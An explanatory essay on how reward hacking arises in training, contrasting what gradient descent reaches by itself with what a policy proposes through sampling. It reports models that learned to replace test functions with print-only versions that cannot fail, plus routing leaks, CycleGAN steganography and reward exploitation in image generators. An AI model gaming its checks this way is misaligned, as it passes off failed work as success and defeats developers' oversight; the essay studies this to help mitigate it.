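# Does gradient descent or the model's own exploration find workarounds in AI training?

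## What it means for training to find a workaround

Developers train an AI model by measuring how well it does and adjusting it to score better. The measurement usually has flaws. A workaround, or exploit, is behaviour that earns a good score through a flaw in the training setup, without doing the intended task. When the score is a reward, a number attached to an output, researchers call this reward hacking. People often say that "the optimiser", or "gradient descent", found the workaround. How true this is depends on the kind of training, and anyone trying to predict which flaws a model will exploit needs to understand how the kinds differ.

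In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (2026), Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard coding exercises from LeetCode. An automatic checker ran each answer and awarded 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately left a flaw in the setup that let an answer replace the function that runs the tests with its own version. No prompt invited the models to do this. From about the 25th training step, both models increasingly submitted test functions that only printed something and so could not fail. After training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of a separate set of problems when it was able to, and solved 1.2% of them when it wasn't. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) describes a coding environment with the same kind of flaw, which induced reward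 hacking in another small model, Qwen3-4B.

Wu and Tang created the loophole, the models wrote the code that exploited it, and gradient descent changed the models until they used the trick almost every time. People disagree over whether "the optimiser found it" largely because they use "found" to cover several of these events.

### Proposing, scoring and amplifying

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that is high when the model does badly at what its developers are training it to do. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that locally lowers the loss fastest, and repeats.

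In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output or episode of actions sampled from the policy. Exploration is whatever determines which outputs are sampled from the policy during training, including chance, tendencies left over from pretraining and, in models that reason before they answer, the reasoning.

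For a workaround to become established in a model, something has to propose the behaviour, something has to score it, and something has to amplify it (make it more frequent). In Wu and Tang's experiment, different parts of the pipeline did these jobs, and the order of events makes it fairly easy to see which part did which.

In a large fraction of rollouts, the models tried to rewrite the test function at the first step, before any update could have taught them to. The checker scored these attempts badly at first, because the rewritten tests contained real checks that the models' own solutions failed, and the updates made such attempts rarer. Between roughly the 10th and the 25th step, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then began rewriting the test function so that it only printed. These rewrites scored well, and the updates made them common.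 Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in five runs with different random seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang explain the return to test rewriting in more psychological terms. The model, unable to earn reward honestly, goes back to rewriting tests with a better strategy, and they suggest that its honest attempts had refined its understanding of what would pass. They may be right, but a simpler explanation would produce much the same curves. Some rollouts happened to contain a rewrite that could not fail, those rollouts scored far above the others, and the update reinforced them. A further experiment fits this explanation. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, the honest period grew shorter and the exploit took over sooner. Weaker reinforcement of honest solutions would explain this regardless of what the models understood.

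Other kinds of training divide the work differently. In supervised training, developers supply the right answer to each example. In preference training, people or AI judges compare outputs. Developers then use the comparisons to train either the model itself or a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs.

| Job | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
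| Propose | No behaviour has to be tried; the derivative of the loss gives a direction of change | A fixed set of output pairs or the policy's own samples, depending on the method | The policy, by sampling rollouts |
| Score | The loss function, which compares the prediction with the supplied answer | Human or AI comparisons, often through a reward model | A test suite, a rule or a judge, which gives each rollout a number |
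| Amplify | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Gradient descent, with each rollout weighted by how its reward compares with a baseline |

Gradient descent amplifies the behaviour in every column of the table. If "the optimiser found it" means only that the optimiser made the behaviour common, the claim is always true but not very informative. The dispute is over the top row.

### Two kinds of learning signal

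The entry in the top row depends on the signal the model learns from, which is either a loss that the training program differentiates or a score that the program assigns to a sample.

Suppose a model in supervised training has to continue "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. If the probability rose to 0.2, the loss would fall to about 1.6. Every operation between the parameters and the loss has a derivative, which makes the chain of operations a differentiable path. The training program can therefore work backwards from the loss to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect it. The update would raise the probability of "Paris" even if the model had answered "Lyon" in each of a thousand samples. Similarly, if an accidental feature of the training data reveals the answer,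 the derivatives take that feature into account, and the model can come to rely on it without having tried it first.

A score provides much less to learn from. Wu and Tang's checker runs a finished piece of code and returns a number. That number has no useful derivative with respect to the code, because code consists of separate tokens and the checker is a program that runs them, so training has no gradient to follow through the checker from a failing answer to a passing one. The number also contains no information about answers the policy did not give.

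Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for one problem. Seven compile but fail the tests, and the eighth swaps in a test function that only prints. Under Wu and Tang's rewards, the eighth earns 3.5 and the others earn 0.5 each, for an average of 0.875. The update makes the eighth rollout more probable and the other seven less so. If all eight had compiled and failed, the printing trick would still earn 3.5, but the update would have no term for it. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method Wu and Tang used, this group would contribute nothing, because GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another and these all earn the same reward.

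Reinforcement learning of language models also uses gradient descent, so it is easy to forget that the gradient does not pass through the reward. Derivatives flow from the probability of each sampled token back to the parameters, and the reward is an external weight on the whole rollout. The name for these methods, policy gradients, has probably encouraged the idea that they follow the slope of the reward wherever it leads, even toward behavior the policy has never sampled.

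### Looking for loopholes

Saying that an optimiser finds workarounds doesn't imply that it has an aim. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" to mean running a search process, such as stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data), that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher proxy reward. The proxy reward is the one used in training, while the true reward expresses what the designers want. The paper makes no assumption about the path from policy to policy, on the grounds that optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often ends at a suboptimal policy.

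Skalse and colleagues say a proxy can be hacked if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but whose proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and a robot that cleans only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value their work at 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy counts, including those that act partly at random, practically every proxy can be hacked. The exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically.

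So a workaround nearly always exists, which is a good reason to distrust reward functions. But this is a theorem about the space of policies, and it doesn't establish whether a given training run will reach any particular policy in that space.

People often talk as if the optimiser searched deliberately, saying that it "looks for" loopholes, "exploits" whatever the designers overlooked, or "will find" the flaw if there is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would be catastrophic, use milder language in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes the result of training as a solution that "a simple optimizer" stumbles on while it adjusts a vast set of numbers "by trial and error". Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, attributes the stumbling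 to the AIs instead, saying that humans force them to "stumble blindly around until they find structures and strategies" that produce the wanted behaviour. These explanations are for a general audience and it would be pedantic to hold them to a technical standard, but switching between the optimiser and the AI as the finder is typical of how people discuss the subject.

One objection is that this description attributes aims and foresight to an update rule. Looking for something ordinarily means having some idea of it and continuing after failures because of that idea. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss at the current parameters and subtracts a small multiple of it from them. The calculation contains no representation of a loophole, no plan to reach one, and no information about more distant parameters.

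Defenders of the idiom can answer that it misleads nobody. Biologists who say that a moth evolved its colouring "in order to" hide from birds can restate the point in terms of which moths survived. Yudkowsky and Soares put quotation marks around the words when they write that natural selection "wanted" or "tried" something. The defenders are right that a metaphor does no harm when the speaker can restate it literally. Anthropomorphism becomes a problem only when someone draws predictions from the metaphor itself.

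When a language model is trained, the policy can follow an instruction to look for loopholes, but gradient descent cannot. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes a testbed the group built, reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Gradient descent was the same procedure with or without that request.

### Natural selection and selective breeding

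Much discussion of optimisers borrows ideas from biology, and these bring assumptions about where new variants come from. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: traits vary, offspring inherit them, and survival and reproduction depend on them. The essay follows Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, in applying these conditions to whole AI systems that compete in a market. The conditions also fit what happens within a reinforcement learning run fairly well. Rollouts vary, the ones that score well become more frequent, and the parameters carry the change into the next round.

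Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Squirrels, in their example, hoard nuts without any concept of winter. Mutation and genetic variation produced squirrels with many different inclinations, and those with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters. Similarly, they argue, gradient descent repeatedly amplifies traits that do well on some behavioural measure, and it tends to reinforce whatever mechanism most easily produces an immediate improvement. They say chatbots flatter users because training often reinforced flattery, which left the models with something like a drive to flatter.

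The comparison with natural selection describes amplification well, but it fits variation poorly. Mutations occur without regard to whether they would help, whereas a language model's rollouts come from a network trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, including a good deal of code and tests for code. Some kinds of rollout are therefore much more likely than others from the start. Random changes to a program would very rarely produce a working replacement for its test function, but Wu and Tang's models tried to write one in a large share of their first answers.

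The analogy with evolution also fits supervised training poorly, because supervised training has no population of variants. There is one network, and its parameters are moved in a direction calculated with calculus, not found by trial and error. The analogy suits methods that perturb the parameters at random and favour the perturbations that score better. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by artificial evolution, that was supposed to generate an oscillation but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In that case, selection among variants did find the workaround. When language models are trained by gradient descent, any trial and error in reinforcement learning involves trying different outputs, not different changes to the parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares know that gradient descent and evolution differ, and their *Resources for Chapter 4* lists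 how they differ as one of the questions the book takes up.

Critics of comparing training to natural selection often propose selective breeding as a better analogy. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, much as breeders choose their animals' living conditions and the traits they breed for, whereas nobody chose the conditions of natural selection. People usually use this analogy to argue that training is more controllable than evolution, but it is more useful here because it shows that a breeder can only select among the animals that are born. If no dog in the kennel shows any trace of a trait, the breeder cannot select for it. A policy gradient has much the same limit, so breeding describes it better than the phrase "the optimiser looks for loopholes" does.

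The breeding analogy is also misleading. A breeder who notices that the fastest dog bites can choose not to breed it, but Wu and Tang's checker gave a fake test function the same 3 points as a correct solution. In that respect, an automatic reward is more like a hard winter than a breeder. Breeding also depends on mutation and the reshuffling of genes for new variants, as natural selection does, so neither analogy accounts for a source of variants that already contains human tricks.

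### Where the shorthand misleads

The phrase "the optimiser found it" is partly right. Training can push a model towards a workaround without anyone intending it and without the model understanding that it is cheating, and the update favours a high-scoring rollout at step 200 just as it did at step 2. The phrase also draws attention to the reward, which is usually where the fault lies. For supervised training, the phrase is almost literally true.

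Saying that training finds workarounds can lead to bad forecasts about reinforcement learning, such as that a model will exploit any flaw if training goes on long enough. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini could still exploit the same flaw, but it kept solving the problems honestly throughout the run. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems correctly, did begin to exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model against an AI judge with known weaknesses and saw no exploitation in 300 steps unless they had first made the exploits part of the model's behavior. These results show that a flaw's existence alone does not determine whether a model will exploit it, though these were finite runs with small models, and a longer run or a stronger model might have gone differently.

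The choice of model also matters more than we would expect if the optimiser did the searching. EleutherAI fine-tuned two families of models on one set of exploits and then tested them on exploits left out of that training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked the new ones significantly more often than before, whether or not the prompt asked them to. The Qwen models did so significantly more often only when asked. Because the experiment used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, it doesn't test how an update would act on the result. It is evidence about what a policy tends to propose, which the shorthand omits.

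The phrase can also narrow the search for remedies. It suggests closing every loophole, which is a discouraging prospect given what Skalse and colleagues proved. Treating proposing, scoring and amplifying as separate steps gives a developer more places to intervene. Wu and Tang left the loophole open and changed the amplifying step. They measured how strongly the model's internal activations in each rollout resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, and cut the reward of rollouts where the resemblance was above the group's average. In their best variant, Phi-4-mini's rate of test rewriting was 24.9% instead of 99.9%, and Llama's was 15.1% instead of 78.9%.

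## Flaws that gradient descent reaches by itself

Gradient descent can lead a model into a flaw that the model has never tried. For this to happen, the flaw must lie on a differentiable path from the parameters to the loss, and the slope towards it must be nonzero at the current parameters.

### A slope without a trial

Suppose a model predicts a number y from two inputs, x and z. Its developers want it to use x, but z was included by mistake and always equals y. The prediction is ax + bz, where a and b are parameters, and the loss is the squared error. At the start b is 0, so z has no effect on the prediction.

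On one example, y and z are both 1, and the model predicts 0.4. The loss is 0.36, and its derivative with respect to b is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 1, or −1.2, so raising b would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises b from 0 to 0.12, and the model starts to use z even though no earlier prediction had used it. That change alone moves the prediction to 0.52.

The second condition matters if the path to z has two parameters in a row. Suppose the prediction is ax + cbz, with b and c both starting at 0. The derivative with respect to b has c as a factor, and the derivative with respect to c has b as a factor. Both are therefore zero, and gradient descent never moves towards the leak, even though it lies on a differentiable path. If c starts at 0.01 instead, the derivative with respect to b is −0.012. The first steps are tiny, but each increase in one parameter steepens the slope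 for the other, so the model's reliance on z grows faster and faster.

In a network with many layers, the backward calculation, called backpropagation, multiplies the derivatives of successive operations to get a derivative for every parameter that contributed to the loss. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that this leaves almost no room for gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which part of a network steers training to protect its own objective. If one part of a network passes something harmful to another, a single update adjusts everything on the path, weakening the harmful part, its inputs, its outputs and the other part's dependence on it. Having lowered the loss in the past does not protect a part from these changes.

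When information about the answer leaks into a network, gradient descent strengthens the parts that carry the information, the parts that use it and the connections between them. This can produce a workaround even if no part of the network represents the fact that there is a leak.

Conjecture's argument concerns an idealised gradient descent, and Conjecture acknowledges in the essay that the argument rests partly on failed attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand. Real training programs cap very large gradients and average over batches of examples, and some networks contain steps that block derivatives altogether. The argument also covers only training in which the model's outputs do not influence its future data, which excludes reinforcement learning. The most important qualification for workarounds is that gradient descent uses only the local slope, so a large gain a short distance away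 has no effect on it. Conjecture counts this as a strength, because a threatened large loss at that distance has no effect either.

### How later tokens reach earlier ones

The clearest case in language models comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Some layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router, usually a single matrix of learned weights, scores each token for each expert. Developers want the experts to carry similar loads, because an idle expert wastes hardware and learns little. Expert-choice routing guarantees equal loads by assigning each expert the same number of tokens, chosen because they score highest for that expert.

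This way of filling places leaks information about later tokens. A language model is supposed to predict each token from the ones before it, because the later tokens don't exist yet when it writes text. But under expert choice, all the tokens in a pool compete for places. Suppose an expert has two places for four tokens, and the first token scores 0.6. It gets a place if the others score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, but not if two of them score 0.8 and 0.9. Whether the expert's output enters the first token's internal representation therefore depends on later text, and the rest of the network can use that difference to predict the later text.

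Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could leak in this way. Take T tokens and N experts, with K experts per token on average. Each expert then has KT/N places, and the number of ways to fill them is the number of ways to choose KT/N tokens out of T. For N experts, that number is raised to the power N. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the number of bits that the routing pattern can carry, and dividing by T gives the bits per token:

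I = (N/T) × log₂ C(T, KT/N) > K × log₂((1 − R)/R), where R = K/N.

With 16 experts and two per token, R is 1/8, and the right-hand side is 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers give just over 50 bits per token. Specifying one token from the paper's vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so in principle the routing could carry about three times the information needed to identify each next token.

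Training might leave this capacity unused. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the pool size. With pools of 8,192 tokens (four training sequences) or 2,048 (one sequence), the loss looked normal. With pools of 512, it was about 10% lower. A small pool makes the leak easier to use because each place depends on fewer competitors, all from nearby text. The researchers then shuffled the tokens across the batch before dividing them into pools, so that most of a token's competitors came from unrelated text. The abnormal drop disappeared, or nearly so. Shuffling removes the useful context without changing the pool size, so this is good evidence that the drop came from information about future tokens.

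The model used very little of the theoretical capacity. Models of similar size in the same paper reach perplexities between 7.9 and 9.6, or about 3 bits of uncertainty per token. A 10% drop is therefore about 0.3 bits per token, compared with a capacity of 50.

A later paper, *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), explains part of this gap by pointing out that an expert chooses the tokens whose scores beat a single cutoff. Anyone who knew the cutoff in advance could route each token without looking at later ones. The total leak through one expert therefore cannot exceed the number of bits used to store the cutoff, often 16 or 32, however long the pool is. Only a cutoff of unlimited precision could carry as much information as Wang's formula allows. The paper proves that it could, using a scheme in which each token's score falls in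 the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, so that each routing decision reveals one more binary digit.

For the example with nine layers and 16 experts, 16-bit cutoffs would carry at most 9 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 bits per pool. That is 4.5 bits per token in a pool of 512, 1.1 in a pool of 2,048 and 0.3 in a pool of 8,192. These are upper limits for a hypothetical model, not predictions for the one Wang's group trained, but they fall as the pool grows, which is the direction the experiment suggests.

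Sun and colleagues also trained expert-choice models and then evaluated them with a routing rule that used no future tokens. With a pool of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation. With a pool of 512,000, the losses were almost the same, at 2.840 and 2.843. A leak would produce a gap like the one with the smaller pool, but Sun and colleagues attribute it to noise, reasoning that the best tokens in a small pool don't reliably show what the router would select from text in general. Both could contribute. A shuffling test could separate them, because it would remove the leak and leave the noise.

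A token either gets a place or doesn't, so no derivative shows how a later token's score should change to push an earlier token out. But from the first step of training, the routing pattern depends on later text, because later tokens also compete for places. Much like the stray input z, the pattern reaches the later layers as part of their input, and their derivatives show how to make better use of it. This account is an inference from the design of the layer, as the experiments measured only the loss.

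Both groups remove the flaw by changing what routing can depend on. Wang and colleagues balance the load with small adjustments calculated from earlier batches, and they note that calculating them from the current sequence would bring the leak back. Sun and colleagues compare each score with a running average of past cutoffs. In their smaller model, this gave a loss of 2.844, almost the same as expert choice with the largest pool.

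### A photograph hidden in a map

In an older case, gradient descent trained one network to hide information in its output and another to read it. CycleGAN is a method for translating one kind of image into another without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. The loss penalised unrealistic-looking images and any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction. The second penalty was meant to make the map preserve the photograph's content, such as roads and buildings.

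The reconstructions were nearly perfect, even though many different photographs fit the same map. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise with an amplitude of about three brightness levels out of 256 to a map ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise did little damage. Most of the information about the photograph was evidently in a faint, fine-grained signal.

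Gradient descent could find the hidden code without trying one first, because the derivative of the reconstruction error passes back through the second network to every pixel of the map, and from there to the parameters of the first network. The derivative shows how to change each pixel to improve the reconstruction, and the penalty for unrealistic maps does little to prevent changes too faint to notice.

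Chu and colleagues checked that gradient descent could find such signals. They started from an arbitrary map, kept the second network fixed, and ran gradient descent on the map's pixels until the network produced a photograph of their choice. An almost invisible change to nearly any map was enough. This is an adversarial attack, a small change to an input calculated to force a particular output, and the paper describes CycleGAN's training as a continual attack of this kind. The necessary change became smaller as training went on, so the second network was growing more sensitive to the signal while the first was learning to produce it. We would expect this if every part of a path changes at once.

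The paper says the model learns to "cheat", and the quotation marks are the paper's own. It proposes adding a fourth channel to the map, where the extra information could be stored openly. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead added a filter that removes high-frequency detail from the generated images. For images of cell nuclei, the filter improved the performance of a separate network later trained on CycleGAN's output.

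### Image generators trained on a learned reward

A reward can also be differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, as in image generation. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Developers often tune them with a reward model that predicts how much people would like a picture. Because a picture consists of continuous numbers and the reward model is a neural network, derivatives can pass from the reward, through the picture, to the generator's parameters. Developers can also ignore those derivatives and use only the reward score, as they do when training language models. Comparing the two methods can show what the derivatives contribute.

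*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the steps that produce the picture. It maximised the scores of an aesthetic classifier more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an earlier policy-gradient method. The pictures improved at first and then collapsed into very similar images with high scores.

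In another experiment, Clark and colleagues gave the generator a prompt such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result a cat. The tuned generator largely kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures. Such classifiers are known to rely heavily on texture, and training on their derivatives led the generator to exploit that weakness.

A generator trained only on scores might also reach this flaw if some of its mice happened to have slightly more cat-like fur than others, but it would have much less information to learn from. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of a million pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by a small amount e in the right direction raises the score by 1,000,000e. If the direction for each pixel is random, the score typically changes by only about 1,000e and is as likely to fall as to rise. The derivative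 gives the right direction for every pixel at once, whereas sampling has to estimate those directions from many noisy scores.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which use the derivatives of the reward, with DanceGRPO, which uses a policy gradient. The comparison uses the same generator, FLUX.1-dev, and the same reward model, HPSv2.1. The paper also proposes a method, SRPO. Trained annotators and experts judged the pictures for 500 prompts.

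| Method | What reaches the generator | Reward score | Match to prompt (GenEval) | Rated excellent for realism | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | Nothing | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | None |
| ReFL | Derivatives of the reward | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | Derivatives of the reward | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | A bare score | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 480 |
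| SRPO | Derivatives of the difference between two rewards | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised the reward by about the same amount, and none of them made the pictures noticeably more realistic to human judges. DanceGRPO, the policy-gradient method, needed 20 to 30 times as much computing time and did the most damage to the match between picture and prompt. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV and had a competing method to promote, and the training runs differed in more than how the reward reached the model. Their table is therefore weak evidence about which method leads to which exploits.

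The exploits seem to depend more on the reward model than on the kind of training. According to Shen and colleagues, tuning on HPSv2 tends to produce reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Either a policy gradient or backpropagation through the reward model could plausibly lead to these flaws. A generator's pictures already vary in redness, so if redder ones score higher, a policy gradient will reinforce them, and backpropagation will turn the pictures red sooner.

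SRPO also backpropagates through the reward model. It scores the same picture twice, once with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with unwanted words, and uses the difference. If the reward model favours red whatever the prompt, a red picture gets a higher score both times, and most of the bias cancels. Realism ratings rose sharply, although the ordinary reward score did not change. Backpropagating through a flawed reward model therefore doesn't have to teach the image model to exploit the flaw, provided developers can remove the flaw's effect on the gradient.

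Shen and colleagues attribute some of the exploits to which denoising steps the gradient passes through. Backpropagating through many steps can make gradients explode, so earlier methods backpropagated the reward through only the last few, which settle details like colour and texture. It makes sense that the exploits would appear in those details. However, Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through just the final step still changed what the generator did throughout the process, because the same parameters operate at every step.

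Generators trained on scores alone have similar problems. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied GRPO to an image generator and found that quality and variety fell markedly without a KL penalty, which penalises drifting from the original model. With the penalty, the generator could reach the same reward and keep its image quality, but training took longer. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns among the shortcuts that appear when one reward applies to every denoising step. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reduces over-optimisation by changing how the update limits large steps, but says it cannot fully eliminate exploits that come from the reward model, and suggests using a larger one. *GARDO* (2025) argues that a larger reward model would still be vulnerable to images unlike those it was trained on.

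Loss of variety occurs with both kinds of training, and researchers disagree about its cause. Clark and colleagues treat it as a sign that the reward is deficient. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising the expected reward is itself the cause. If one picture scores higher than every other, a model gets the highest average by producing only that picture, even when the score is accurate. This argument seems right where nothing in the objective rewards variety. It also means that a collapse onto a few pictures reveals little about whether training found the exploit through derivatives or through samples.

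### Slopes through a critic

Many rewards have no derivative. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives physical simulations as an example and notes that developers who want to backpropagate must first train a differentiable stand-in, even if the simulation is accurate. The generator's gradients are then computed through the stand-in, so any errors in it can affect them.

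Some reinforcement learning methods for continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, have used two networks for years. One, the critic, learns to predict future reward from a situation and an action, and the other, the actor, chooses the action. Training passes derivatives from the critic's prediction, through the action, to the actor. Suppose the arm has only tried forces between 0 and 1, and the critic's prediction is still rising at 1. The update then moves the actor towards an untested force, such as 1.1. If the critic is wrong about forces above 1, the actor learns from that error. When the arm tries the new force, the actual reward can correct the critic, but when training uses only a fixed record of past actions, nothing corrects it.

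So reinforcement learning can sometimes move towards an exploit without sampling it first. In this case the exploit is a flaw in the critic, and the real reward may have no matching flaw. Language-model training sometimes includes a critic too, but normally uses its prediction only as a baseline to subtract from the reward, so no derivative passes through the critic to the chosen tokens. If developers used the output of a detector of bad behaviour as a loss, gradients would pass through the detector, and training could then lower the loss without removing the behaviour.

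### How far a slope reaches

Gradient descent can also miss a large flaw that is a short distance away. Take a model with one parameter x and the reward

R(x) = −(x − 1)² + 20 exp(−(x − 4)²/0.1).

The first term is the intended reward, which is highest at x = 1, where it equals 0. The second is a flaw, a narrow spike at x = 4 that lifts the total to 11. Since this is a reward, training climbs the slope instead of descending it. The slope is

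−2(x − 1) − 400(x − 4) exp(−(x − 4)²/0.1).

At x = 0 the slope is 2, and the spike contributes less than 10^-60 of it. Gradient ascent with small steps moves right and stops at 1. The whole function is differentiable and the spike's slope is never exactly zero, but the intended term outweighs it everywhere between 1 and about 3.37. A run that started beyond that point, at 3.5 or 5, would climb the spike.

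Suppose training samples x from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores each sample. About one draw in 535 lands within 0.2 of the flaw. Every value in that range gets a reward above 3, well above the best intended reward of 0, so a policy gradient would reinforce it strongly. With eight samples per update, this would happen every 67 updates on average. Sampling can therefore find a flaw that following the exact slope misses, but how often it does so depends on the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one draw in 94 million would land in that range.

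Programming exploits can resemble the spike. For example, Wu and Tang's models gained little from rewriting the tests until the rewritten tests could not fail. The toy example shows that a differentiable path to a flaw is not enough for gradient descent to reach it if the flaw is too far away for its slope to affect the updates. It cannot show how common isolated flaws are in networks with billions of parameters, where there are far more directions to move in and noise in the updates can carry a model over a dip.

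### Routes that the router never took

The division between supervised training and reinforcement learning is less clear inside a mixture-of-experts model. In the more common kind of routing, each token goes only to the few experts that score highest for it. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on the learning signal. The derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's score depends on how that expert's output differs from the combined output of the selected experts. An expert that wasn't selected has no output to compare, so its derivative is exactly zero. The next-token loss can refine the weights given to the selected experts, but it has what the paper calls a "counterfactual blind spot", because it contains no information about whether a different set would have predicted the token better.

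They looked for its effects in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the model's own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At the last mixture-of-experts layer, they compared the router's choice of experts for each token, the standard route, with 32 sampled alternatives that used the same number of experts. On tokens that nearly every route predicted confidently, the choice made almost no difference. On the 6.9% of tokens that the alternatives predicted poorly on average, the standard route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. The best route raised the probability of the correct token on these from 40.2% to 60.6%.

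Those figures make the router look worse than it probably is, because the best of 33 routes, picked with hindsight, will nearly always beat any one chosen beforehand. On the same tokens, the standard route ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance. It looks like a middling choice on hard tokens, about what we would expect from a router that was never trained on how the alternatives would have performed.

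Load balancing provides some exploration by making a model use a wider range of experts. But the balancing term depends on how often each expert runs and on the router's own scores, and it contains no information about which expert would have helped with a particular token. To get that information, Yoon and colleagues had to sample alternative routes for hard tokens and measure the loss of each. They then trained the last router to favour the best route over its current choice, which changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On competition mathematics, this slightly raised the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The paper presents the gain as evidence that better routes existed inside the trained models, not as a finished method.

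The training data here contained every correct answer, and the model was trained with an ordinary supervised loss. The router still had an exploration problem, because the model computes only the experts that the router selects. For the same reason, gradient descent could not find a workaround that depended on an unselected expert until load balancing or some other change in the router's scores happened to bring that expert into use.

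## Why a policy gradient reinforces only what was sampled

A policy gradient update has a term for each rollout the policy produced and none for any other output, much as an expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets no derivative when the router doesn't select it. The form of the update follows from a few lines of algebra behind REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. PPO and GRPO, which are widely used on language models, refine REINFORCE.

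### Where the reward enters

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and let R(y) be the reward for y. The mean reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible output. Training is supposed to change the parameters so that J rises. Changing the parameters changes π(y), but it doesn't change what the checker pays for a particular piece of text. R(y) therefore goes through the differentiation as a constant:

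∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

The policy gradient formula uses the reward as a number, without differentiating it. It therefore contains the gradient of the policy's probabilities but not the gradient of the checker that assigns the reward.

Nobody can calculate this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. REINFORCE turns the sum into an average that a program can estimate from samples. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y),

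∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y),

which is the average value of R(y) ∇log π(y) when the policy itself draws the outputs. The program samples N rollouts, y₁ to y_N, and uses

(1/N) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ).

The factor ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of yᵢ fastest. Backpropagation computes it the same way as for a text in a supervised training set. A REINFORCE update is in effect supervised training on the model's own outputs, with each output's gradient multiplied by its reward.

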